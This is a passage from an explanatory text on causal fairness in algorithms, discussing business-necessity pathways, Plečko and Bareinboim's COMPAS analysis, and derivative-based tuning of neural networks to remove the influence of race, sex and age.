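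Blocking only the direct pathway can be much less wasteful. Suppose a college uses one cutoff for everybody, and the chance of graduating rises with the test score. If minority applicants at the cutoff are no more likely to graduate than others with the same score, no alternative can improve both diversity and the number of graduates. Lowering the cutoff for minority applicants would reduce the number of graduates, and raising it would reduce diversity. But if minority applicants at the cutoff are more likely to graduate, a lower cutoff for them would improve both, and a college that ignores race misses that improvement.

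*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) responds to the theorem by judging decisions only by their effect on people's lives. Many undominated policies can satisfy this measure, so a college would not have to choose one that everybody dislikes. But the college would lose the information about pathways that disparate-treatment law requires.

### Business necessity as a range

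Under the weak form of the business-necessity defence described earlier, an allowed pathway may carry as much disparity into a score as it carries into the recorded outcome, and other pathways may carry none. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) require the two disparities to be equal on allowed pathways. They use this rule to connect demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, with predictive parity, although the two usually conflict. Predictive parity is the part of calibration that requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of the outcome in every group. If business necessity covers no pathways, all three effects must be zero, which gives demographic parity. If it covers every pathway, the prediction must reproduce all the differences in the outcome, as a perfectly calibrated score would.

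Other choices allow some pathways and block the rest. Suppose the firm with the 26-point gap trains software on its past rejections. The gap in the software's scores should be 0 points if no pathway is allowed, 12 if only career gaps are allowed, 16 if career gaps and age are allowed, and 26 if all pathways are allowed.

Matching the average effects does not guarantee predictive parity, though. Adding random noise to every score would leave the averages unchanged, but people with the same score would then tend to have different outcomes in groups with different base rates. The rule also uses the recorded outcome as its standard, so software that copied the firm's past treatment of career gaps would satisfy it here, however unreasonable that treatment was.

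Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to COMPAS for a court that allows only the spurious effect. The table shows how many percentage points each pathway adds to the rate for non-White defendants compared with White defendants. The adjusted predictions come from a method that removes the direct and indirect effects.

| Route | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
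| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through offence record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two routes and passes on the third, where the effect on COMPAS does not differ significantly from the effect on reoffending. Even a court that accepted offence records as a business necessity might object that the effect along that route is 2.6 points larger for COMPAS than for reoffending.

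Plečko and Bareinboim go too far when they conclude from the 6 points that COMPAS violates the doctrine of disparate treatment. Some or all of the 6 points may come through questionnaire answers missing from the public data. The figure is a good reason to demand access to the software, but it does not show that the software uses race as an input or that anyone intended it to.

### Accuracy lost on each route

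A court weighing business necessity may want to know how much accuracy depends on a disputed pathway. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as part of a justification. Their 2024 paper measures this loss for each of three pathways. They train a neural network for every combination of blocked pathways, penalising it when an effect departs from its target. They then average the accuracy lost by blocking each pathway over all six possible blocking orders, as with Shapley values.

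For COMPAS, they measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender.

| Blocked route | Accuracy lost | Reduction in racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| Through offence record and charge | About 12% of AUROC | 5 points |
| Spurious, through age and sex | About 6% of AUROC | 3 points |

Blocking the spurious route narrowed the gap by 0.5 points for each 1% of AUROC lost, compared with about 0.4 for the indirect route. In credit-card default data, blocking the indirect effect of sex lowered AUROC by 5% and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, while blocking the other two routes made no clear difference. The hypothetical bank keeps the indirect route because it reflects customers' spending behaviour. In US salary data, blocking the direct route narrowed the gap most for the accuracy lost.

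They conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. This is unsurprising, because a constrained model cannot beat the best unconstrained one at predicting the same outcome. The sizes of the accuracy losses are more useful, but they measure agreement with the records. If police watch black people more closely, part of the 12% is a loss of accuracy in predicting whom the police will arrest.

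The accuracy lost by blocking also depends on what "blocking" means. In one of their examples, A is sex, the mediator is W = βA + noise, and the outcome is Y = αA + γW + noise. A linear predictor with no direct or indirect effect cannot use A or W, so it also ignores differences in W between people of the same sex. A developer could instead use γ(W − βA), which keeps those differences and has no total effect, because a direct effect cancels the indirect one. The predictor that ignores W has a larger mean squared error, by γ² times the variance of W within each sex. Silva disagreed with Plečko and Bareinboim about whether to let effects cancel in this way.

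### Tuning a network to ignore an attribute

Most causal measures compare two values of an attribute, which is awkward for age. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) instead uses derivatives, which measure how fast the prediction changes as one input changes. Its main method blocks direct effects in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary neural network on all the inputs, including the protected attributes.
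2. Make a copy of it.
3. Define a penalty with three parts: how far the copy's predictions move from the original's, how strongly the copy responds to forbidden inputs, and how much its response to allowed inputs has changed.
4. Retrain the copy to make the total penalty as small as possible.

The last part of the penalty prevents the copy from using allowed features as stand-ins for the attribute. In one simulation, the true influences of a forbidden input and two allowed inputs were −1, 1 and 1. When the researchers penalised only the forbidden influence, it went to 0, but the other two fell to about 0.5 because the network had moved part of the forbidden influence onto the allowed inputs, which were correlated with the forbidden one.

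A predictor can meet both goals perfectly only if the forbidden and allowed inputs do not interact. In the version of the firm where a career gap adds 40 points to a man's chance of rejection and 70 to a woman's, no rule that ignores sex can reproduce both figures. In such cases, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each part of the penalty.

Edström and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They blocked the direct effects of race, sex and age together, and allowed the routes through prior offences and the charge. The table lists the weight for removing forbidden influence first, then the weight for preserving allowed influence.

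| Network | Accuracy | Forbidden influence left | Change in allowed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weights 10 and 10 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Weights 10 and 1 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Weights 10 and 0 | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Since 47% of the defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 53% of the time. The original network improves on that by 16 percentage points and the tuned ones by 11 to 13. The differences in accuracy between the tuned networks are within the margin of error, so the main reason to prefer one over another is how it treats the two kinds of influence.

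Equal weights may be a worse compromise than they look, because the derivative understates the remaining direct effects of race and sex. Both have only two values in these data, and a network can be almost flat at both values and still change between them. With equal weights, switching the entry for race changed the network's raw score by 0.08 on average, down from 0.29. Switching the entry for sex changed it by 0.11, down from 0.38, so more than a quarter of each direct effect remained. With weights of 10 and 1, both changes fell to 0.00. A developer who must show that the software ignores race and sex would therefore need something like that version, even though it distorts the allowed influences about four times as much.
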